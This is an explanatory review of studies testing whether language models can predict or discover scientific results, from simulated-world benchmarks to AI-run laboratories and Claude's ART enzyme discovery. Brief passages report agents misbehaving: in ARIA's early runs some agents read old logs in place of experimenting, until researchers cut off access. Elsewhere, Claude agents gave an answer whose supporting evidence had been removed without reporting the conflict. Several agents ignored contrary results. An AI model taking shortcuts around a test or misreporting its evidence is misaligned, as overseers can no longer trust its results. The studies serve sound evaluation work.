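Gaps in the literature would matter less if models could predict the missing results. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested this with BrainBench, a set of recent neuroscience abstracts, each paired with a copy whose results had been altered. Language models picked the original 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human experts. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the results, so they were also using the background and methods.

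BrainBench covered only published results, so a model could do well partly by learning what kind of finding journals publish. A newer test, described in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids this problem. It uses 96,000 hypotheses built from three biological datasets, two of which come from large screens that report results whether or not they are interesting. These results show, for example, whether a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. Given up to 16 related results, the model estimates the probability that a hypothesis is true.

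Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 rated the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But under a standard measure of forecasting error, neither model's probabilities were significantly better than always answering 50%. Both models underestimated how many hypotheses were true, although training on a literature full of positive results might be expected to cause the opposite error. This may be because most drugs don't affect most genes, whereas the researchers had arranged for half the hypotheses to be true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities somewhat but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

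In Wang and colleagues' study, a language model scored 0.506 without any records, which is further evidence that models can predict a good deal from what they have already learned. In one case, the simple copying method predicted that a change to the training algorithm would help, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The language model, with no records, correctly predicted that it would hurt, and by almost exactly how much. The system already used a version of that algorithm, so the change had little left to improve.

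Igoe and colleagues also trained a smaller open model on tens of thousands of their hypotheses, with the true outcomes. It ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time, better than either of the larger models. When they trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, its probabilities remained sensible, but without results from that field it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true.

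## Agents that experiment in simulated worlds with hidden laws

A model that lacks results from some field could try to get them by experimenting. Researchers test this in simulated worlds with invented laws. No text contains these laws, so the model can't succeed by remembering them, which it might do in a test on historical text. The experiments run on a computer, so the model can do as many as its budget allows.

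### How Unsatz works

In many such tests, the agent starts out knowing part of what it would otherwise have to discover. DiscoverPhysics, for example, has 22 worlds with unfamiliar physics, but according to *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) the agent knows from the start that it is looking for laws of motion. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) leaves the agent much more to discover. Its name plays on "ansatz", physicists' word for the trial form of an equation before anyone has worked out its numbers.

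In one of their worlds, the agent can measure two populations and set how fast a nutrient flows in. It doesn't know that there are two hidden resources. Each population grows on one resource and uses up the other population's, so the two compete only through the resources. Most of the worlds have the form

ẋ = f(x, z, u),  ż = g(x, z, u),  y = h(x, z) + noise

The dots mean rates of change. x stands for quantities the agent can set or disturb, z for hidden ones, u for settings such as the nutrient flow, and y for the measurements. The agent has to work out f, g and h, and how many hidden quantities there are.

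In this world, each experiment uses some of the agent's 243 units. A standard run uses 2, choosing the starting populations uses 3, and suddenly adding to one of them uses 6. Holding a population fixed, which shows how it affects the other, uses 8. Changing the nutrient flow uses 10, a run over a wider range uses 14, and a single reading of a hidden resource uses 15.

The agent writes its hypothesis as a short program and leaves the numbers in it blank. A separate program, the fitter, finds the numbers that best match the data the agent has collected and reports the remaining error. Fitting doesn't use any of the agent's budget for collecting data, but the agent can't run its own code.

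Ji and colleagues judge the final program by how well it predicts experiments the agent never saw. Some of these experiments start outside the range the agent could normally use, some involve new interventions, and some run several times longer than usual. In worlds without randomness, the agent succeeds if the program's typical error is less than a tenth of the natural variation, even on the hardest group of tests.

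A computer generates the worlds from secret random seeds and, in most domains, discards any that match one of 300 named laws. It keeps a world only if the true program passes when fitted to data that the experiment budget allows. This budget is 2.5 to 4 times the minimum needed for a sufficient set of experiments.

GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Of the other seven models, Muse Spark 1.3 solved 24, Grok 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max 23 each, GLM 5.3 22, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash 18, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 17 each. Of the 64 worlds without randomness, GPT 6 Astra solved 39, while nine conventional methods for finding equations or training neural networks solved 14 between them, even though they could use the data GPT had obtained.

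These models found laws that were in no text, and they could hardly have guessed them. In most domains the generator rejects any world whose structure takes fewer than 48 bits to specify, so a blind guess at the exact structure would be right at most about once in 280 trillion attempts.

But a program can solve a world by predicting it without having exactly the right law. Of the 230 programs that passed, only six had the same terms as the true program. In the world with two populations, GPT used 242 of its 243 units on 18 experiments and seven readings of the hidden resources. It correctly found that there were two resources and passed, but it was wrong about which population consumed which resource.

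### Enough data, wrong equations

An agent can fail because its experiments were uninformative or because it wrote the wrong equations. To find out which, Ji and colleagues fitted the true program, with its numbers left blank, to the data each failing agent had collected. The fitted program passed the hidden tests in 268 of the 490 failed episodes (55%). In another 180, it passed only when the fitter started from the true numbers, so the data were good enough but the fitter's random starting points had missed the best fit. In the remaining 42, the data were too poor to determine the numbers.

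They also exchanged programs and data between agents, using only worlds that GPT had solved.

| Program | Data it was fitted to | Passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT's final program | Experiments bought by an agent that failed | 193 of 210 |
| The failing agent's final program | Experiments bought by GPT | 11 of 197 |

Some of these fits started from the numbers that came with the program. With random starts alone, the results were still far apart, at 136 and 7. Ji and colleagues also refitted 248 of the failing programs with much more computation, and none passed.

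They conclude that the difficulty is in finding the structure, not in the data. This is mostly right, but data that are sufficient to fit the true equations may also fit wrong ones. About half of the failing programs that ran properly in worlds without randomness (163 of 321) closely matched their agents' own data. Those agents had little sign that anything was wrong and would have needed a different experiment to find out.

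DeepSeek's attempt at another world with two populations is a good example. Its revised program fitted the data much better than its first, with 76% less error, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest nutrient flow, the new equation for the second population, b, was

ḃ = −0.427b + 0.441b²

According to this equation, the population shrinks if it starts below 0.97 and grows without limit if it starts above. The population never rose above 0.97 in the runs DeepSeek had done at that flow. DeepSeek could have tested the equation by starting a run at 1.25, where it predicts that the population explodes well before the run ends. So DeepSeek made a mistake in its choice of experiments as well as in the equation.

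Hidden quantities explain only part of the difficulty. When four agents repeated 18 worlds with every hidden quantity measured, they solved 17 of 72 episodes, up from 8. The same agents solved 45 of 60 episodes in comparable worlds that never had hidden quantities. An agent can also know what affects what and still get the equations wrong. In a network of twelve parts, GPT and DeepSeek both found all sixteen connections. GPT used equations in which effects level off and passed, while DeepSeek assumed that every effect was proportional and had about ten times the error.

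All nine models could test their ideas on the same terms, but the best solved almost three times as many worlds as the worst. The gap must come from differences between the models themselves, including their training. This counts against the view that language models mainly lack a chance to test their ideas.

Sutton could point out that none of the models learned anything lasting, because their weights stayed fixed. Ji and colleagues tested a substitute for lasting learning by giving agents a program from one world to start from in a second world that shared a mechanism with the first. Agents with a correct program solved the second world in 15 of 42 episodes, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. When the second world lacked the shared mechanism, a correct program made little difference. An agent can therefore use a written record to apply a discovery from one task to another without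 changing its weights, if the discovery was correct.

### ARIA's invented instruments

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), tests the argument that models trained on text can find only simple variations on rules they have already seen, no matter how many instruments they can use. The paper's agent, Albert, uses a language model in several roles. Albert proposes hypotheses, chooses one to test, runs the experiment on made-up instruments, and repeats this for up to 24 hours. The five simulated worlds are loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, and each has about five rules that don't hold on Earth.

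GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any other world. Newer models did much better than older ones, but the scoring is generous because it counts only the best of three runs and doesn't penalise wrong rules. An agent that found three rules and invented two more would score the same as one that found only those three. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strange the rules are.

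In early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of experimenting. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this cheating, since old logs are useful evidence. A new lab member would probably start with the old notebooks too. But reading the logs ruined the comparison between runs, so the researchers cut off access.

In a separate task, agents had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material. Measurements were noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. Letting the agents write code or keep notes on strategy helped surprisingly little. With code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Some of Gemini's programs were so large that they ran out of time.

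### What feedback helps a model propose better laws

These tests compare models that all receive feedback. A more direct way to measure the value of feedback is to take some of it away. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested agents that chose experiments on genes and molecules. The agents did just as well when the real results were replaced with randomly shuffled ones, so they must have been relying on prior knowledge of the genes and molecules and learning nothing from the experiments.

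In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) made it harder to rely on such knowledge by hiding the names of the variables and, in three of their four sets of tasks, the subject as well. In their system, Claude Opus 5.5 proposes equations. A numerical program fits them, estimates how probable each is, and picks the experiment expected to be most informative. Claude then proposes more equations.

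The researchers compared four versions of the system that differed in what Claude saw between rounds: how probable each equation now was, where each equation's predictions had gone wrong, both, or neither. On the two sets of tasks where they tried this, predictions were best with both kinds of feedback and worst with neither. Either kind alone generally helped. The test shows that a language model proposes better equations when it can see how its earlier ones failed. It doesn't show what would happen without any data, because all four versions kept running experiments and fitting equations.

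To compare equations, the system uses a measure called model evidence:

evidence = ∫ p(θ) · p(data | θ) dθ

θ stands for the unknown numbers in the equation, and p(θ) for how plausible each value was beforehand. The evidence is therefore an average over all the values the equation allows, not the result for the best one. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.00098. If any bias is allowed, the probability is highest at a 60% chance of heads, where it reaches 0.00119. But averaged over all possible biases it is only 0.00043, so the evidence favours the fair coin by more than two to one.

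The agents in Unsatz saw only the error of the best fit, which tends to favour more flexible equations. Also reporting the evidence for each equation might have prevented some of their mistakes, but probably not all, because an equation can have strong evidence and still fail far outside the range of the data.

Yuh and colleagues also gave Claude 20 observations and a list of 12 equations that included the right one. Claude picked the right one 79% of the time, and choosing by evidence raised this to 85%. But on one set of tasks, Claude was right only 18.5% of the time, compared with 63% when choosing by evidence. On another set, Claude did better than choosing by evidence. These laws are simpler than most of those in Unsatz, but the results suggest that recognising a good equation is often easier for a model than coming up with one.

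### Whether agents revise their hypotheses

A discoverer also has to give up an idea when the results go against it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of 619 laboratory reasoning tasks and used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* The paper itself gives the number of tasks as 626.

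In a typical task, an agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated sample by adding chemicals and noting colours and solids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then gave each step in the records of the agents' work a label, such as hypothesis, test or evidence, and marked how the steps were connected. Experts who checked 25 of the records agreed with about 96% of the labels.

| Share of records in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
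|---|---|---|---|
| Left at least one result unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

The two headline figures make the agents look worse than they were. A single unused result is enough to count as ignoring evidence. If an agent overlooked 5% of its results, a record with 20 results would have a 64% chance of being counted. This may be why Claude, which tended to run the most tools, was the most likely both to leave a result unused and to revise a hypothesis. And the 26% is a share of all records, including those where nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. It is not the share of contradictions that agents acted on. (Text in the paper's appendix also gives much lower rates of revision than its table, without explaining the difference.)

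However, in 53% of the records, the agent stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In another experiment, agents that took over near the end of a failed attempt succeeded at most 12% of the time on the tasks that most depended on forming and testing hypotheses. The earlier attempt may have used up some of the sample, but the agents also seem to have kept its wrong ideas.

Newer evidence is mixed. In Unsatz, agents often began with a textbook law, such as the standard equations for predators and prey. In 360 episodes, the agent fitted a known law at some point but ended with a program that matched no known law. In 267 of these, the final program fitted the data better than the known law had. Agents can therefore drop a familiar idea when they can measure that another fits better.

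Language models can also calculate how evidence should change a belief. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked models to work out which invented class a protein belonged to, given starting probabilities and a series of measurements. The correct method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each class by how well that class predicted the measurement, then rescales the results to add up to one. Models generally did not follow the rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models followed it exactly in the simpler worlds, and with code they came close to the correct probabilities even where no exact formula exists.

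But an agent that can calculate the right belief may still not act on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from a dataset. Claude agents noticed the evidence was missing but often gave the original answer anyway, and still earned 77% of the credit. They often kept that answer even when the data supported a different one. Some of these answers may have come from what the models already knew about biology. A scientist might also trust well-established biology over one odd dataset, but would normally report the conflict.

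Making agents write down their beliefs may help stop them from ignoring results. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work formed and tested hypotheses but never explicitly updated a belief. It did so when a protocol required it to link every change of belief to evidence. In *EvoSCM* (2026), agents keep an explicit causal model and revise it as results come in. Other language models could use these causal models. If a change of format can get agents to update their beliefs, ignoring results is probably not a fixed limit of models trained on text.

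### What invented worlds leave out

Every law in Unsatz is a program written in a language that the agent is given, with a fixed set of functions such as powers, exponentials and thresholds. The agent can therefore build the right law from parts it already has, but a chemist has no such guarantee. This difference matters less for prediction, since 105 of the 230 passing programs lacked a function that the true program used and so couldn't reproduce it exactly. It matters more for discoveries like Einstein's, which relied on mathematics that he didn't at first know he would need.

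The instruments are also unusually good. In several domains the signal is between 30 and 1,000 times as strong as the noise, and experiments never fail for practical reasons such as damp glassware. Unsatz includes some useless measurements and warns the agents about them. Despite the warning, 115 of the 127 final programs in worlds with such measurements tried to predict at least one of them, so agents would probably have more trouble with the messier data of a real laboratory.

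Someone has to know the answer to score a test like this. In Unsatz, the agent can also be sure that a solution exists and that it is allowed enough experiments to find it. Researchers working on an open question have neither assurance, and they often have to find the question first. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tested twelve models in worlds with altered physics, where they could move objects and build tools but had no research task or hints. Only one model made any discoveries. This supports Wolf's view that asking a good question is a separate skill, though it also shows that one model already had some of that skill.

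In other ways, invented worlds are harder than real science. The agents in Unsatz couldn't write code to analyse their data, as most research agents can. Their general knowledge was also of little use, because the laws were random combinations of parts. Real laws are related to one another, so a chemist with a new compound can start from existing measurements of thousands of similar ones.

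## Agents connected to real laboratories

Unlike experiments in simulated worlds, real ones take hours or years, use up materials and often fail for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. Researchers have connected language models to real experiments in three ways. A model can propose hypotheses for people to test, use the results to plan the next round itself, or search data that others have already collected.

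### Hypotheses that people test

Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), is a team of agents built on the company's language model, Gemini. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise and rewrite them. An agent then compares the hypotheses in a tournament and gives them Elo ratings, like those of Go players. The ratings rise the longer the system runs, but they measure only the system's own assessment of its hypotheses. When experts ranked the answers of four systems to 11 research problems, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected if all four were equally good.

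Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They can build their own heads but have to take tails from phages. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know why the same cf-PICIs turn up in different species of bacteria, when most phages infect only a narrow range. Their experiments showed that cf-PICIs take tails from many kinds of phage, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist, which ranked the same answer first within two days.

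Much of that answer was already in print. Penadés's group had published a 2023 paper whose title said that this family of cf-PICIs "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", and New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system had been given the paper. At the time of the paper, the group thought a cf-PICI could use tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to drop that restriction. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together. Swanson made the same kind of connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Such connections are still valuable, because experts who knew the same papers had taken years to make this one. But Penadés also told the BBC that the system's four other hypotheses made sense. His group's experiments showed which of the five was right.

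The system's proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, are a better test because nobody knew the answers in advance. Cancer specialists picked five drugs from its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of the five stopped leukaemia cells growing in the laboratory. The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no previous evidence against this cancer, and one of the three they tested worked. Without a comparison group, such as drugs the specialists chose unaided, it is hard to say how much of this success was due to the system.

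KIRA6, the drug with no previous evidence, shows what the experiments added. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the non-leukaemia control cells needed 180 nanomolar. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to halve their growth would harm the control cells first. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that results like these support only the narrow claim that the system produced candidates which then received support from test-tube experiments under expert guidance. That seems right, because binimetinib, another drug that worked on cells, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or returned.

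Some of the system's ideas were also less new than they appeared. It proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, automates more of the work. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin, like Co-Scientist, was the subject of a paper in Nature. Its developers asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows the debris that light-sensing cells shed. Robin proposed boosting this process with ROCK inhibitors, drugs that block a particular enzyme. People ran the experiments on cells, an agent called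 Finch analysed the data, and Robin used the analysis to propose more drugs. The strongest of those tested was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

According to *Robin* (2025), other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, but nobody had proposed them for the dry form to help cells clear debris. So most of the idea came from the literature, and the experiments showed which drug worked best. Finch, the agent that analyzed the data, also needed carefully written prompts from experts to give reliable results. A drug that makes cells in a dish swallow more debris may still not prevent vision loss in patients.

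### Results that go back to the model

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave GPT-5 much more feedback in a project on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Scientists break open bacteria, keep the contents (the lysate), and add DNA for the protein they want, along with chemicals that supply energy and building blocks. The aim was to find the mixture that makes protein most cheaply. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory prepared them and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each one made. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round.

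Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The laboratory tried about 36,000 mixtures in six months, including follow-up tests. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram for a recipe another group published in 2025. It also made 27% more protein per litre.

| Round | Mixtures tested | What changed, apart from new results |
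|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without data, and people adjusted the stock solutions to reduce noise |
| 2 | 1,656 | No major change |
| 3 | 3,586 | People added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got internet access, analysis software, fuller data and the rival recipe, and people improved the DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 6 | 7,809 | A new method of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

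The largest improvement came in round 4, but so much changed in that round that nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the earlier results. Rounds 2 and 5 are better evidence that GPT-5 learned from its experiments, because it had little new to work with in those rounds besides the results. In round 2 it found cheaper mixtures that made about as much protein, and in round 5 it found cheaper ones that made more.

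Part of the 40% saving also came from using less lysate and DNA, whose amounts GPT-5 didn't choose. These two ingredients made up more than 90% of the cost of the published recipe. Ginkgo's robots put fixed amounts of both into every reaction, and these were lower than in that recipe (25% lysate instead of 30%, for example). The cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, and by the paper's figures, roughly $330 of that drop came from the lower amounts of lysate and DNA. GPT-5 still deserves credit for finding mixtures that worked well with less of them, and so do the people who improved the lysate.

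According to Smith and colleagues, people in the laboratory mostly prepared and loaded materials. People also wrote the robots' instructions, bought the new ingredients and fixed solutions that were clogging or separating. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's results measurable but its limitations significant.

The most important limitation is that the researchers compared their best mixture with figures from another laboratory's paper. They didn't test a conventional optimisation program with the same robots and number of reactions, although other groups had already used machine learning to improve this kind of reaction. With 36,000 attempts, a much simpler method might have done well too. Another useful control would be to give GPT-5 shuffled results, as Gupta and colleagues did in their tests on genes and molecules, to see whether feedback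 from the real results improves its performance.

Some of GPT-5's success clearly came from its training. Before it received the rival recipe, it suggested several ingredients that made that recipe cheap, including ribose, a sugar. It suggested more than 20 new ingredients in all, and several ended up in the best mixtures.

The project also tested Silver and Sutton's warning about judging ideas before anyone tries them. In the first three rounds, a second language model scored GPT-5's designs in the role of a senior scientist. Both high-scoring and low-scoring designs produced some of the best mixtures, and costs kept falling in the two rounds when the researchers chose among valid designs at random. This suggests, though not conclusively, that the second model's scores were a poor substitute for running the experiments.

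AI systems do not always need laboratory feedback while designing. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes sessions of up to 48 hours in which Claude ran specialised design software. Two outside firms then made and tested the proteins. Some of the strongest designs bound several times more tightly than the best published result, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing firms, concluded that Claude was at least as good as an expert at operating the design software. Like AlphaFold, this software draws on decades of measured protein structures, whereas GPT-5 had no comparable archive for mixtures of 20 or so ingredients.

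### Misread experiments at the A-Lab

The quality of a closed loop's measurements limits how well it can work. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic materials from powders. Software trained on published recipes chooses the ingredients and temperature, and robots mix and heat the powders. A program then identifies the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of peaks that a crystal produces when it scatters X-rays. If too little of the target has formed, the system changes the recipe and tries again. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

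In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. About two thirds were probably known materials that the program had mistaken for new ones. The predicted compounds were ordered, with each element in its own set of positions in the crystal. Real samples are often disordered, with two similar metals sharing the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions, and their X-ray patterns can differ by only a few faint peaks. The program looked for the ordered version because the theory had predicted it, and accepted a rough match.

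The A-Lab's leaders defended the project as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory can do, but granted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully. Errors in the program's analysis mattered because the system used it to decide whether to stop. When the program wrongly reported success, the robots moved on to the next compound. The A-Lab received feedback from real experiments, but its software misinterpreted it, and more experiments of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

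GPT-5's task was safer in this respect because a fluorescent protein glows in proportion to how much of it there is, and every plate included known amounts for comparison. Most scientific questions don't have such a convenient signal.

### Searching data that already exist

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system without any new experiment. The company's scientists gave it one instruction, to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, without human input, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins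 and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

The discovery was a side result. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme gene from a phage, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. The system, now called ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and 3 to 21 copies of a DNA sequence about 200 letters long. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, in which an array of repeats stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target.

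In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why earlier searches could miss something like this. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features someone chose beforehand, so it misses any other oddities. A person would notice them but can't read that much DNA. Spending one minute on each of the 200,000 enzyme clusters would take a full-time researcher more than a year and a half.

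The database contained the pattern but not its purpose. Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory tests that the array produces a set of separate short RNAs. Data that others had published on one phage show that, a quarter of an hour after it infects a cell, up to 8% of its RNA comes from the array. An organism is unlikely to make that much of something useless. But the scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what ART does. To find out, someone will probably have to intervene by disabling its parts and seeing what changes.

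The history of CRISPR suggests how long discovery might take. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared recorded sequences, much as Claude might, and found that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of phages. They suggested that CRISPR was a defence against phages. This remained a hypothesis until 2007, when experiments showed that bacteria that had gained a matching sequence became resistant to the phage.

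### The dispute over who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had found the same thing earlier. He told the Spanish news site elDiario.es that he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*). His private Claude account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it if the company had. He thinks a likelier explanation is that people and earlier research guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

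Anthropic says its scientists gave Claude "only high-level direction". According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), the company denied in September that Claude had been trained on user transcripts and said its biology team could not access them. Yoon and colleagues also cite the records of the agents' sessions, in which Claude finds the repeats by examining the DNA.

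The records are good evidence that Claude looked at the sequences, but they don't rule out that something in its training made it more likely to notice them. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin whom Recul quotes, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their choice of enzyme family was an informed guess about where to look. Mestre's drafts are unpublished, so outsiders can't yet compare the two findings.

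The dispute matters for the claim about feedback as well as for credit. If Claude and Mestre found ART independently, existing data were enough for anyone who looked in the right place. If Mestre's work reached the model, Claude had received an expert's unrecorded evidence, which models usually lack. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded his analyses. A success would show that Claude didn't need his analyses, but a failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

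### Delay, noise, cost and ambiguous failure

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", and that automated laboratories can remove it. They can reduce it, but each reaction in the Ginkgo project still had to sit for about 20 hours. Claude can now design a protein binder in a day or two, but making and testing it takes weeks. Trials in patients take years, and automation cannot shorten the time a disease takes to progress.

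Noise makes each result less informative. In the first round of the Ginkgo project, identical reactions on the same plate could differ by more than 40%. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, and people reduced the typical variation to 17%. With four copies of each mixture, the average is still uncertain by about 8.5%. If 7,500 mixtures were all equally good, the best would look about 30% better than the rest by chance alone. Smith and colleagues therefore retested their best mixtures in other containers. In the original plates, results for two of the top six had varied by more than half their average.

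Smith and colleagues report that ingredients and disposable equipment, not staff, account for most of the cost of an automated laboratory. Every reaction in the laboratory uses up lysate, whereas a proof checker can test a million attempts for little more than the price of electricity.

Failure is the hardest result to interpret. One of GPT-5's plates made no protein because GPT-5 had made an error in its code for converting units, which left only two sugars in each well. A system that took the result at face value would have concluded that the intended mixtures were useless. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, a true one passes its test 70% of the time because experiments often go wrong, and a false one passes 5% of the time. After one failure, there is still a 24% chance that the hypothesis is true. A second failure lowers this to about 9%, but only if the two failures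 had independent causes. If the glassware was damp both times, the repeat adds almost no evidence. Experienced chemists often recognise such problems through tacit knowledge, which a model may not have. An agent that tends to ignore contrary evidence has a further problem, because it can always attribute a failure to the equipment.

Testing is also falling behind the supply of ideas. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and about 25% said it had shrunk. The survey doesn't show that AI caused the growth, but the result is consistent with the cases above. Co-Scientist, for example, produced 30 leading drug candidates, and the specialists chose five to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new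 bottleneck in science.

Good judgement matters more when experiments are scarce. If a laboratory can test only five of 30 ideas, its progress depends heavily on which five it picks, so a model that predicts results slightly better could save months of work. Better prediction and more feedback can partly replace each other, but most researchers will need both.

### What the laboratory added

| Case | What existing records supplied | What the laboratory added |
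|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist on bacterial DNA | That cf-PICIs take tails from phages | Which of several plausible explanations was right |
| Co-Scientist on leukaemia | Known drugs and how they act | Which drugs worked, and on which cells |
| Robin | The link between ROCK inhibitors and eye disease | That ripasudil was the strongest drug tested |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Which ingredients were worth trying | Which of thousands of mixtures was cheapest |
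| A-Lab | Recipes and predicted compounds | Real samples, which software often misidentified |
| ART | The enzyme, its partner gene and the repeats | That the array produces separate RNAs |

These cases strongly support the part of the claim about unmeasured facts. The models suggested good candidate drugs or ingredients, but nobody could have learned from the literature that KIRA6 would be 175 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against another.

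These cases give much weaker support to the idea that the model itself has to run the experiments. People tested Co-Scientist's hypotheses after it had finished, and Claude found ART's repeats in sequences that other scientists had collected. Robin, GPT-5 and the A-Lab's software did use new laboratory results to decide what to try next. Rounds 2 and 5 suggest that this helped GPT-5, but the size of the benefit is unknown because there was no comparison with shuffled results or an ordinary optimisation program.

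## AI research, where experiments run on computers

AI research avoids most of the practical problems of a physical laboratory. A language model can write the code for an experiment, run it and read the result, often within hours. But unlike mathematics, AI research is empirical, because logic alone can't establish whether a new way of training a network will help. If a lack of feedback is holding models back, they should do well in AI research before they do well in chemistry.

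These experiments still take computing time. The records that Wang and colleagues used to predict the results of AI experiments took an average of about 65 hours each to produce on an H100 chip, and the leading companies experiment at a much larger scale. A model without enough computing time to test all its ideas has to choose which ones to test.

### Ideas before and after someone tried them

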